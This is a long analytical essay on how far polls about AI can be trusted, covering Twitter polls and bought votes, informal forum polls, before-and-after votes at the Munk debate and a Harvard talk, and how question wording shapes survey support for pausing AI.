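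The Digest also knew how its respondents had voted in 1932. Weighting their replies to match that election's result would have put Roosevelt ahead in the electoral college, though it would not have removed all the bias. A podcast would need reliable facts about its whole audience that explain who answers. Professional pollsters have much more information and still struggle with non-response bias. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) examines this bias in a poll on the 2024 presidential election, even though matching is meant to make respondents resemble the wider population.

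### Polls on Twitter

Twitter, now X, has let users run polls since 2015. In *Election Polls on Social Media*, Scarano, Vasudevan and colleagues (2024) studied those about the 2020 presidential election. They estimate that users posted about 130,000 such polls and cast more than 20 million votes. The researchers selected 1,440 polls that asked people whom they supported or who they thought would win. Donald Trump averaged 58% in these polls but received 46.8% of the actual vote. Conventional polls underestimated his share, averaging 42%, but their error was less than half as large.

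The polls leaned the same way overall, so averaging so many of them did not cancel out the error. Individual results also varied much more than those of conventional polls, with a standard deviation of about 27 points compared with about 3. Any single result therefore depended heavily on who happened to see the poll.

Much of the bias could arise without cheating. Twitter does not reveal who votes in a poll, so Scarano and colleagues looked at the people who wrote, shared or liked each one. About three quarters of the people who wrote the polls were men, and those who shared and liked them leaned to the right. In a statistical model of 595 polls, the characteristics of all these people, such as age, politics and how often they posted, accounted for about half of the variation in the results.

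The researchers suggest that analysts could use such characteristics to correct the polls. That might work, but similar hopes have failed before. *A meta-analysis of state-of-the-art electoral prediction from Twitter data* (Gayo-Avello, 2012) reviewed attempts to predict elections by counting or analysing tweets. Every one of those studies was written after the election it covered, and finding a correction that fits a known result is much easier than finding one that will fit the next result.

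### Bots and bought votes

People can also buy votes in online polls. Scarano and colleagues set up test polls on Twitter, cast one genuine vote in each and ordered 100 more from online shops. The shops delivered between 119 and 137. Twitter's public total included the bought votes, but a private count, visible only to the poll's author, showed only the genuine one. Twitter may have had a filter that recognised the fake votes but removed them only from the private count.

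This gave the researchers a way to look for fake votes in real polls. They asked 984 people who had posted election polls for their private counts, and 22 replied. In those polls, 57% of the public votes were missing from the private counts. But some genuine votes go missing too. When the researchers ran a poll among colleagues without buying any votes, 40% did not appear in the private count. The 22 who replied were also a self-selected sample, and anyone who had bought votes had good reason not to reply. The study is therefore convincing evidence that people could buy votes, but much weaker evidence of how many people did.

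Automated accounts, or bots, were another problem. The accounts that shared and liked election polls looked more like bots than those that shared and liked other polls. Bot-like accounts were more common in the two weeks before the election than in the two weeks after.

A small poll on AI would be easy to rig. If 300 people voted and split evenly, 100 bought votes for one side would make the result 62.5% to 37.5%. Most people would see that as a clear majority, and an outsider would have no way to check the result.

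The possibility of cheating also gives people an excuse to dismiss results they dislike. In December 2022 Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, asked its users whether he should step down as chief executive. Of the 17.5 million votes, 57.5% were in favor. Fortune (2022) reported that Musk replied "interesting" to a user who suggested, without evidence, that bots had voted. Musk could have had his staff examine the votes, but people outside the company had no way to check them.

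Biased polls can make people distrust accurate ones. Scarano and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the 2020 election polls on Twitter, or 2,500, questioned conventional polls, news coverage or the election itself. Someone whose side wins every poll they see online may conclude that a proper survey showing the other side ahead is rigged.

### What informal polls are good for

The hosts of The Artificial Intelligence Show say they run their survey to learn about their audience, and an informal poll is a sensible way to do that. For choosing an episode topic, the views of their keenest listeners may be more useful than those of the average American. Thirty-eight of the 53 respondents thought it was a problem that a few large laboratories hold so much power, although 26 of those 38 thought it was unavoidable at this level of innovation.

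A poll can also show that a view exists within a group. *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2025, offered a scale of 21 positions, from subsidising superintelligence everywhere to never building artificial general intelligence. Its organiser was tired of hearing people at both extremes claim that the community was on the opposite side. Of the 39 votes, five were for never building it, ten for some form of pause now, and eight for a pause if a particular event happened or AI crossed some threshold. Twelve were for other regulation, two were neutral, and two were for speeding up AI in a safety-minded American laboratory. The organiser warned that "there could be large sample bias". The 15 votes for stopping or pausing still show that the community is not uniformly in favour of acceleration, although they do not show how common either view is.

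Informal polls are perhaps most useful for finding arguments. One forum voter chose no regulation and no subsidy, the most pro-acceleration vote at the time they commented, but said this position was temporary. They thought today's systems were no riskier than smartphones, but that more capable ones would call for liability rules and perhaps economic rights for the AI systems themselves. In the comments on *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, another voter who had chosen moderate regulation later realised that they would also support a pause after a major disaster or mass unemployment. Vote counts alone would not have shown either voter's conditions. One Live Science reader proposed a tax on training large models, which was not among the poll's options.

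The LessWrong website had no polling tool, so *Poll on De/Accelerating AI* listed each position in a separate comment and asked readers to mark the ones they agreed with. Readers seemed to mark anything they thought was good, even if they considered it insufficient. This method is good for finding policies that many people could accept, but its totals are not comparable with those of a poll where everyone picks one answer.

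Repeated polls can track opinion only if the same kinds of people keep answering. Trump's share in Twitter election polls dropped sharply right after election day in 2020. Few voters can have changed their minds within days, so the mix of people answering probably changed. The same could easily happen to a podcast's poll. Suppose the hosts repeated their question and the original 53 people answered as before, but 40 supporters of a slowdown also answered after a campaign group sent them the link. Support for a balanced approach would fall from 79% to 45%, and support for slowing down would rise from 2% to 44%.

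Small improvements would make such polls far more informative. The hosts could choose 200 people at random from a mailing list and remind them until most had answered. Suppose 120 replied and 95 of them chose the balanced approach, about the same share as in the real poll. Support among all 200 would then be between 47.5% and 87.5%, depending on the views of the 80 who didn't reply, and the usual margin of error would apply when generalizing from the 200 to the whole list. The hosts could ask the same 200 people again a year later to see which of them had changed their minds. Informal polls would still be useful because some people refuse to talk to professional pollsters. Scarano and colleagues suggest that such people may be happy to answer a poll by someone who shares their politics, so researchers could use informal polls alongside proper surveys to learn about people they would otherwise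 miss.

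## Votes taken before and after debates and talks

Organisers of debates and public talks can poll the same people twice, whereas a podcast that repeats its poll may reach different listeners each time. In an Oxford-style debate, two teams argue for and against a fixed statement, called the motion. The audience votes before the first speech and again after the last. The team that gains more votes between the two votes wins, even if most of the audience still disagrees with it.

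If the team with more votes at the end won instead, the result would depend mostly on who had bought tickets. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016) chose to study this format in *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* because its scoring separates the effect of the debate from the audience's earlier leanings. The separation is imperfect, as the best-known debate on AI risk shows. The audience also chose to attend, so neither vote measures public opinion.

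### The Munk Debate

On June 22, 2023, the Munk Debates, a Toronto series, held a sold-out debate at Roy Thomson Hall on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* lists the speakers. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, argued for the motion. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued against it. Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion, 33% disagreed, and 92% said they might change their minds.

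Accounts of the second vote differ. Von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* reports that support was at 61% at the end of the debate video. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the official result as a three-point swing against the motion, which puts the final vote at 64% to 36%. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* reports a four-point swing. Rounding could explain the one-point difference. For example, a fall from 67.4% to 63.6% is 3.8 points, but it looks like three when both figures are rounded. LeCun and Mitchell won on any of these counts, although more than 60% of the voters still disagreed with them.

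The voting system broke down at the end of the evening, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. The number of replies is unknown. If nobody had changed their mind, but half of the motion's supporters and 57% of its opponents had replied, the result would still have been 64% to 36%. The three-point swing is therefore very weak evidence that the debate persuaded anyone.

### Net change and individual change

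Munk Debates (2023) later announced that "only 3 percent of the Munk Debate audience changed their opinions", but three points is the net change in the vote. People who moved in opposite directions cancel out, so the votes don't show how many changed their opinions.

Suppose that 1,000 people voted both times, and that one in ten on each side changed their mind.

| | Agreed after | Disagreed after | Total before |
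|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed before | 603 | 67 | 670 |
| Disagreed before | 33 | 297 | 330 |
| Total after | 636 | 364 | 1,000 |

A hundred people have changed their minds, but support has fallen by only 3.4 points, from 67% to 63.6%, which matches the official result after rounding. The official figures are also consistent with 30 supporters and no opponents switching sides, or with 360 supporters and all 330 opponents doing so. Anywhere from 3% to 69% of the audience may therefore have changed sides.

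In the table, both teams are equally persuasive, since each wins over a tenth of the people who disagreed with it. LeCun and Mitchell come out ahead because they had twice as many people to win over. If support starts at p, a share a of supporters leaves and a share b of opponents joins, then support changes by

(1 − p) × b − p × a.

Because 67% of the audience sided with Bengio and Tegmark in the first vote, they had to convert opponents at about twice the rate at which they lost supporters to keep the same share in the second.

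Organisers can avoid the confusion by publishing a table of who switched. Intelligence Squared US, a debate series in New York, has recorded individual switches since 2012. *Winning a Debate* examined 88 of its debates and found six in which the official loser had won over a larger share of both the undecided voters and the other side's supporters. In a 2018 debate on whether safe spaces are dangerous, the team in favour of the motion won over 44% of the other side's supporters and lost 26% of its own to the other side. It also won more of the undecided voters. But it had started with 57% support to the other team's 25%, so its support fell by one point while the other team's rose by ten.

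### The advantage of starting behind

In Overcoming Bias' *Why Refuse To Debate*, the economist Robin Hanson collected the results of 27 debates and found that the side with less initial support almost always gained. Another economist, Alex Tabarrok, explained why this is odd in Marginal Revolution's *Debating Economics* (2009). If the teams are evenly matched, an audience that starts out split 30 to 70 should on average end up with the same split, because people should not be able to predict which way new information will move them.

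Tabarrok considered the explanation in the table above, that equal rates of switching move more people out of the larger group. He thought it more likely that many people who first vote "undecided" are lying. In one debate, 30% of the audience claimed to have no view on whether it is wrong to pay for sex, and he doubted that so many adults had never formed one. Such lying can't explain the Munk result, because the published percentages include no undecided voters.

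Later data made the pattern look less universal. Drutman (2016), in *How to Win at Intelligence Squared US*, studied 119 debates and found that popular positions tended to lose support, most of all on science and technology. On economics and politics, they were about as likely to gain support as to lose it. *Winning a Debate* found little bias when the sides started close together, but opponents won six of the seven debates in which at least 60% of the audience supported the motion beforehand. The Munk motion started with 67% support, so its opponents, LeCun and Mitchell, were probably favourites before anyone spoke.

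Three points is also a small swing. Among people who had taken a side, Drutman found an average swing of 10.3 points towards the winner, and a median of 15.3 in debates on science and technology. He suggested that audiences know less about these subjects and get fewer hints from their political party about what to think. Vice reported that at an earlier Intelligence Squared debate, support in the hall for the motion "Don't Trust the Promises of Artificial Intelligence" rose from 30% to 59%. But the online vote was 87 to 57 against the motion, so even a large swing in one audience may be a poor guide to another.

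People can also vote tactically. A supporter of one team can vote for the other team before the debate and honestly after it, which makes it look as if their own team converted them. If 20 people in an audience of 1,000 did this, their team would appear to gain two points and the other to lose two, changing the margin between them by four points.

Gene Epstein directs the Soho Forum, a debate series in New York. His *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results* describes a newsletter post in which one side of a December debate urged readers to game the vote. That side won by 2.43 points, although he had no evidence that the post affected the result. He thinks tactical voters on the two sides usually cancel out, which is plausible but hard to check. He treats any margin below five points as a dead heat, and 14 of the forum's first 60 debates were that close. The forum also counts only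 people who vote both before and after a debate. The Munk organisers could not have done the same if they didn't know who had answered their email.

Bryan Caplan, who had just won a debate on immigration under these rules, called them "deeply flawed" on Econlib (2020). He pointed out that a debater whose position nobody holds at the start cannot lose. He also suspected that the most effective arguments are those the audience has rarely heard, understands immediately and likes the sound of, whether or not they are good.

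### What changes minds in a debate

Zhang and colleagues analysed 108 Intelligence Squared debates to test whether better arguments win. They identified the words each team relied on in its opening speeches, then tracked how both teams used those words and new ones in the discussion. Winners took up more of the points their opponents raised during the discussion, usually to challenge them. A statistical model using such patterns predicted the winner 65% of the time, compared with 60% for one based on counts of applause and laughter.

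*Winning on the Merits* (Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2017) added the content of the arguments. Its model sorted each debate's topics into strong and weak ones for each side, and predicted the winner 74% of the time, compared with 66% when it used only style. People who didn't know the results rated the winners' topics as strong 44% of the time and the losers' 30% of the time. This is encouraging evidence that substance matters. However, the two studies used mostly the same debates, and both tried to predict the official winners, who may have won partly because they started with less support.

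A strong debate performance can move people towards either side. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) ran 100 written debates between experienced human debaters and a language model. Five people rated each debate, and their views tended to shift towards the side they thought had won. The model won about half of its debates. It scored higher than the humans on clarity and confidence, but about the same on evidence and on how convincing it was.

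Debates probably change fewer minds when people have already firmly decided. *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions* (2025) found that televised election debates have at best a modest effect, and that about 80% of viewers had already settled on their vote. Few people had a settled view of AI risk in 2023, so an audience's opinion could be easier to change, and to change back.

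### The Harvard talk

The second example comes from a talk Nate Soares gave at Harvard on March 11, 2026, about the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had gathered beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's answers to an anonymous survey before and after the event.

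The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded by outside intervention. People chose one of seven brackets, from "under 5%" to "above 95%".

About 180 people attended. Of these, 129 answered before the event and 113 after it, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 people. Of those 89, 29 gave a higher probability afterwards, 6 gave a lower one and 54 gave the same one.

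The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median jumped more because Kestin and Soares recorded each answer as the midpoint of its bracket, so the median could take only seven values. With 89 people, the median is the 45th-lowest answer. Before the event it fell in the 40–60% bracket, recorded as 50%, and afterwards in the 60–80% bracket, recorded as 70%. If 44 people had already answered 60% or more, a single listener moving up from the middle bracket would have raised the median by 20 points and the mean by about 0.2. The mean is the better summary here, although a listener's change from 59% to 61% is still recorded as a 20-point rise.

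People who knew less about the subject moved more. Converting the paper's percentages into people gives these results:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 points |

One more person, who had heard nothing about the subject before, also moved up. The ten experts were self-described, and only two changed their answers, so the fall among them could easily be chance, as Kestin and Soares also say. The overall pattern is stronger, but the survey asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just heard several surprising arguments might have decided they had known less than they thought, which would link low reported familiarity to large changes in answers.

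The share of listeners who were very or completely confident in their estimate also rose, from 17% to 28%, and people who raised their estimates tended to become surer of them. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that listeners really changed their beliefs. They could be right, but someone who gave the answer the speaker wanted might also have claimed more confidence in it.

### What else could explain the change

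Chance is an unlikely explanation. If each of the 35 people who changed their answers had been equally likely to go up or down, at least 29 would have gone up only about once in 17,000 events. Something that evening raised the estimates, but without a control group it is hard to tell whether it was the arguments. Kestin and Soares could have had a similar group, chosen at random, hear a sceptic or a talk on another subject and answer the same questions. They could also have asked everyone again a month later to see whether the change lasted.

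Some listeners may have wanted to please the speaker, who had just argued for an hour that AI could kill everyone. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that anonymous answers reduce that pressure but don't remove it. Both had also been on stage, and Soares had a book and a cause to promote, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the study, though they reported its weaknesses openly.

Forty people answered only the first survey, and some may have left because they were unconvinced. Their absence could have made the effect look larger than it was, but it probably did not reverse its direction. If none of the 40 changed their minds, the share who moved up falls from 33% to 22%. Even if none of them raised their estimates, 23 would have had to lower them for as many people to have moved down as up. That is unlikely, since only 6 of the 89 matched listeners moved down.

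The audience was also worried before the talk. Its initial estimates were about ten times the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers from which Kestin and Soares adapted their question. They give several possible reasons, including who chose to attend, the assumption they added to the question that nobody would impede the companies, and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

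### Believing in a risk and wanting a pause

Neither audience voted on whether to pause AI development. The Munk motion did not mention a policy, a probability or a date. Tegmark's institute had published the open letter calling for a pause three months earlier, but someone could agree with him about the threat and still think the letter was a mistake. Dario Amodei similarly takes the danger seriously but opposes a pause.

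In the Harvard survey, Kestin and Soares came closer to policy when they asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%. But agreeing with that sentence does not commit anyone to stopping AI development. It comes from a 2023 statement whose signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and all three companies went on building more powerful models.

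Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how much it would lower the risk of catastrophe. Suppose one listener puts the risk at 70% but thinks a two-year pause would reduce it only to 69.5%, because rivals would carry on. Another puts it at 5% and thinks the pause would reduce it to 3%. If each accepts the earlier break-even figure of 0.75 percentage points, the first should oppose the pause and the second should support it, although the first thinks catastrophe is 14 times as likely. A third might expect no catastrophe but still want a pause to protect jobs.

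The Harvard question assumes unimpeded development, which widens the gap. Someone who expects governments to step in could answer 70% and still think the actual risk is small. They may want regulation rather than a pause, or may trust that regulation is coming.

Adding a policy to the motion creates another problem, because people with different views can vote the same way. In 2023 the Soho Forum debated whether AI threatens humanity's survival in a way "that must be actively addressed by government", according to Reason's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* Someone could vote against that motion because they see no threat, or because they fear it but distrust government. Those who voted in favour could support anything from safety tests to a ban.

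To find out what an audience thinks of a pause, organisers would have to ask about it separately, saying what would stop and for how long. A deliberative poll would be a better test than a debate. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes the method, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Researchers poll a random, representative sample of citizens and give them balanced reading material. The participants discuss it in small groups, question experts who disagree, and then take the poll again. Asking about both the risk and a pause each time would show whether the people who become more worried are the same ones who come to want a pause.

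## What representative surveys of the public find, and how wording changes the answer

To find out what a whole population thinks, pollsters also need answers from people who would never attend a debate on AI or follow a podcast about it. Ideally, they draw a sample in which everyone has a known chance of selection. They then weight the answers so that people from groups that replied less often count for more.

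### How pollsters draw and weight a sample

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. From September 24 to 28, 2026, AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 American adults from a panel that NORC had recruited at random.

If university graduates make up 35% of adults but 50% of respondents, pollsters count each graduate's answer as 0.7 of a response (35/50) and every other answer as 1.3 (65/50). They adjust for several characteristics at once. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) lists the government's Current Population Survey and the turnout and result of the 2024 presidential election among its benchmarks. The Literary Digest could have adjusted its 1936 poll to match past votes in the same way.

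Weighting makes a survey less precise because a few heavily weighted people can move the result. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July and reported a margin of error of 3.48 points. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 2.7 points, so the survey was only as precise as a simple random sample of about 790 adults.

People who agree to join a panel may also differ from those who refuse in ways that no census records, such as how much they trust institutions. Many cheaper surveys use opt-in panels, whose members volunteered online, and their margins of error are meaningful only if the weights have removed the effects of self-selection. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which polls on AI regulation, recruited 1,007 likely voters this way for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). AIPI notes that the pollster YouGov got similar results when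 it repeated some of AIPI's questions in 2023. But YouGov also relies on volunteers, so the two could share an error.

### What the main surveys asked

No sampling method can correct for the wording of a question, and the best-known surveys on slowing AI used quite different questions. Verasight, a polling company, paid for the survey reported in its *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) presents a survey for the Future of Life Institute. Common Dreams reported the Data for Progress poll on the Sanders and Casar proposal. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of the institute's questions.

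| Date | Sponsor | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2025 | Verasight | 1,509 adults | Support a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations exist? | 67% yes, 16% no, 17% unsure |
| September–October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults | Support each of several approaches to advanced AI? | Nearly three-quarters for slow, heavily regulated development; just under two-thirds for an immediate pause until safety is proven |
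| June 2026 | AIPI | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory guardrails or no regulation? | 78% guardrails, 8% no regulation, 14% unsure |
| June 2026 | AIPI | Same | Mandatory guardrails or a ban on more powerful AI until research proves it safe? | 66% guardrails, 21% ban, 13% unsure |
| June 2026 | AIPI | Same | The same ban or no regulation? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation, 19% unsure |
| September 2026 | Data for Progress | Over 1,300 likely voters | Support a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence? | 68% yes, 25% no |
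| September 2026 | AP-NORC | 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Respondents in three of these surveys answered different questions, so the similar headline figures, all between 64% and 68%, don't together show that two-thirds of Americans want a pause.

### "Too fast" does not mean "pause"

Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast might want a pause, a slower pace, protection for their job or more time to get used to it. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that about half of all AP-NORC respondents thought it very or extremely important for the government to promote innovation, so at least one in seven must have held both views. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. That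 is closer to what Dario Amodei and Sam Altman proposed that month than to the Sanders and Casar bill.

The answer options also affect the results. In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between developing AI carefully and developing it rapidly to stay ahead of China. About eight in ten chose careful development and two in ten chose rapid development. There was no middle option, so people who were content with the current pace had to choose one of the two. When AP-NORC let people say that the pace was about right, 27% did so, and the shares on either side were smaller than in the Fox poll. The comparison is rough because the questions differ in other ways and few people object to developing AI carefully.

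A middle option can also attract people because it sounds reasonable, as the "balanced approach" in the podcast poll probably did. AP-NORC's middle option was less appealing to people unhappy with how things are going, because choosing it meant approving of the current pace.

Some people have no opinion, but not every survey records that. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% said AI was advancing too fast, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% were not sure. The share who said "too fast" was almost the same in the AP-NORC poll seven months later. The people who were unsure in Pew's survey may be the kind who say "about right" when a poll does not offer "not sure" as an answer.

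### Support for a pause when there is an alternative

Verasight's question is easy to say yes to because the pause is temporary, "some experts" have proposed it, and it ends with stronger regulations, which most people already want. The question does not mention the downsides of a pause, what China would do, or what would happen if the regulations never came. 67% were in favour, 36% strongly and 31% mildly.

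The Data for Progress question combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so voters who wanted only one of them could not say so. Still, 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans supported the package.

AIPI's survey is the best evidence on how much of this support depends on the alternative offered. Its "ban" was close to Verasight's pause, since it would make more powerful systems illegal only "for the time being", until research had proved them safe. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, much like Verasight's 67% to 16%. But when the alternative was mandatory guardrails, 66% chose the guardrails and only 21% chose the ban, a third as many as before.

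The most likely explanation is that many people who say yes to a pause want the government to act on AI, and a pause is the only option the poll gave them. AIPI did not let anyone choose among all three options. But if its respondents were consistent, at most 21% would have put the ban first, at most 8% would have chosen no regulation, and between 44% and 66% would have chosen guardrails.

The Future of Life Institute's survey fits this explanation. Bryson Gillette let people support as many approaches as they liked, and more than a third must have supported both a pause and slow, heavily regulated development. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, but even more supported heavy regulation, so at least a few must have supported both. Approval of this kind is evidence of which approaches people would tolerate, but it is little help in judging which one they would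 choose.

### Objections and wording experiments

AIPI says that it paired each policy with its strongest objection, but the published wording only partly supports this. The three choices in the table contain no objections. The description of guardrails mentions preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control but no drawbacks, while the description of no regulation mentions no benefits. The 78% to 8% result is therefore probably more lopsided than it would be if respondents had seen fair arguments for both sides.

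AIPI did include the critics' case when it asked about eight individual policies, and support ranged from 55% to 71%. The least popular was working with other countries on shared safety standards, which 55% of voters supported and 26% opposed after reading that China might carry on without restrictions. AIPI also asked whether people agreed with three statements about keeping AI under control, without giving counterarguments, and between 82% and 86% agreed. Some of that difference must come from the proposals themselves, since an off switch is harder to oppose than a treaty.

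Pollsters can separate the effect of wording from the effect of the policy by randomly giving each half of the sample a different version of the same question. For example, they could ask one half about a pause "until stronger regulations are in place" and the other half about a two-year pause. The difference in support would measure how much the condition matters. With 1,500 people split evenly, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about five points.

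The AI Policy Institute says it used "split-sample experiments" and found between 59% and 78% support for federal oversight across eight framings. However, its published results do not show separate groups, and the eight questions concern different policies, from national-security tests to binding standards. The results therefore cannot show how much wording alone changes the answer.

AIPI asked two questions that offered, in identical words, a ban on new data centres in the respondent's community. When the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban, compared with 38% when the alternative was data centres with AI guardrails.

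### Agreeing by habit and answering on the spot

People tend to agree with statements a pollster reads to them, particularly if they have not thought about the subject. Survey researchers call this acquiescence, and it probably accounts for some of the 82% who told AIPI that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. By that point, respondents had also read several questions mentioning bioweapons, cyberattacks and nuclear attacks. A few questions later, many of the same people must have preferred guardrails to a ban. The two answers are consistent, but the later one makes the 82% poor evidence of support for stopping.

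AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025) reports an Axios Harris poll in which 77% wanted businesses to develop AI slowly and "get it right the first time". That statement is hard to disagree with because it pairs slow development with getting AI right, which few people would oppose.

But people do not agree with every criticism of AI. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits, and 46.2% disagreed that humanity should not have the power to create it. About two-thirds thought that using AI in science and technology would let humanity go beyond its current limits. If most answers came from a habit of agreeing, majorities would have agreed with the criticisms too.

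Many respondents also form their opinions during the survey. Only about half of the people in the Future of Life Institute's survey had often thought about AI's long-term effects, and fewer than half knew that AI systems can already deceive people. Before asking about policy, Bryson Gillette gave them long descriptions of expert-level and superhuman AI. These included arguments from both sides and the claim that many researchers think the step from one to the other could take months or even weeks. Reading this helps people understand the question, but the results then show the views of people who have just read the institute's briefing, which most voters have not done.

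Some polls record how many people are unsure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review of the field, includes a question on whether federal regulation of AI will go too far. Of the Americans surveyed, 41% thought it would not go far enough, 27% thought it would go too far, and more than a third were unsure. Opinions on a technical question such as limiting training runs are probably weaker still, and a campaign or an accident could change them quickly.

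### How much people care about AI

In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 77% of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Four months later, AI came last among 13 issues in a survey of 1,502 registered voters (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*, Semafor).

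Both results can be right. It is easy to call a problem urgent when a pollster asks about it by itself, but in a ranking voters have to weigh it against everything else they worry about. The ranking is the better guide to how people will vote, and it helps explain how Congress could do so little about something that most voters call urgent. But priorities may be changing. In AIPI's June survey, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue.

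In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten people said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said so about competing with China, which is the Trump administration's main reason for building AI quickly. Republicans cared more about competing with China than Democrats did.

### Who paid for the survey

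A sponsor can influence a poll's result by choosing the questions, their order and the headline. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Data for Progress works for progressive causes, and Sanders and Casar are progressives. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment". AIPI's and Wisconsin's results do not fit that claim.

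A poll can be accurate even if its sponsor has an interest in the result, though that interest is a reason to read the question closely. The poll Gold reported was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had spent money to defeat. Bores presumably wanted many voters to say AI was moving too fast, but only half did, well below the 64% in AP-NORC's poll.

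### Which results survive a change of wording

Surveys most consistently find that far more Americans think AI is moving too fast than too slowly. In early May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% said too fast and 2% said too slowly. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, which asked about the use of AI rather than its development, found about 60% and 6%. In surveys that offered a middle option, no more than 8% wanted AI to move faster. Voters also consistently prefer mandatory safety rules to leaving the companies alone, even when they hear the case against the rules.

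Majorities of both parties say AI is moving too fast, but the gap between the parties depends on the survey. It was 22 points in the AP-NORC poll (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans) and five in a YouGov poll at the end of May. AIPI calls partisan differences "negligible", with gaps of two to six points on its main safety questions, but its sample of about 340 Republicans was too small to reliably distinguish a six-point gap from none.

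The surveys differ on whether younger or older people are more concerned about AI. AIPI found that 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and over. The AP-NORC poll three months later found more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 and over. Different questions and samples probably explain much of the disagreement. Young people have recently become more negative about AI, according to Gallup (2026), but opinion is unlikely to have reversed so much in three months.

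Changes over time are more trustworthy when the pollster has kept the same wording. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac University in March that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share expecting more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%, while the share with no opinion fell from 15% to 9%. The question has no middle option, which may inflate the shares expecting harm but would not explain their rise.

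Support for a pause depends on the wording much more than any of these results does. About two-thirds of Americans will accept a pause when a pollster proposes it as a temporary step towards regulation, but only perhaps a fifth prefer it to mandatory guardrails. Campaigners who cite the two-thirds figure should add that most of those people would apparently accept guardrails instead.

### The votes on data centres

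In the November 2026 elections, 40 of 41 ballot measures related to data centres went against the industry. Krueger argues that these voters objected to more than power bills and buildings, and want a pause on AI itself. He also cites two races for governor. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated Greg Abbott after campaigning for an immediate moratorium on building data centres, and in New Hampshire, Kelly Ayotte adopted the same position and won re-election.

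These votes are better evidence of strong feeling than survey answers, but they are weak evidence about a pause, because nobody was voting on one. People can oppose a data centre near their home and be happy for a company to train its models elsewhere. The measures also reached the ballot in places where somebody cared enough to put them there, so those voters are not a representative sample of the country. And voters weigh many issues when they choose a governor.

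The reasons people gave for opposing data centers before the election mostly concerned resources. In a poll described in RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*, 18% cited water use, 18% energy use and 14% broader environmental effects. Another 14% said their main concern was a negative view of AI itself, a significant share but much smaller than the other three groups combined.

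AIPI's data centre questions give Krueger's reading more support. A third of the local ban's supporters gave it up in favour of guardrails on AI safety, security and jobs, which would not have saved any water or electricity. Those people seem to have cared about how companies would use the data centre, but they accepted the building once there were rules for AI. The 38% who still wanted a ban may have had mainly local objections or wanted AI development to stop.

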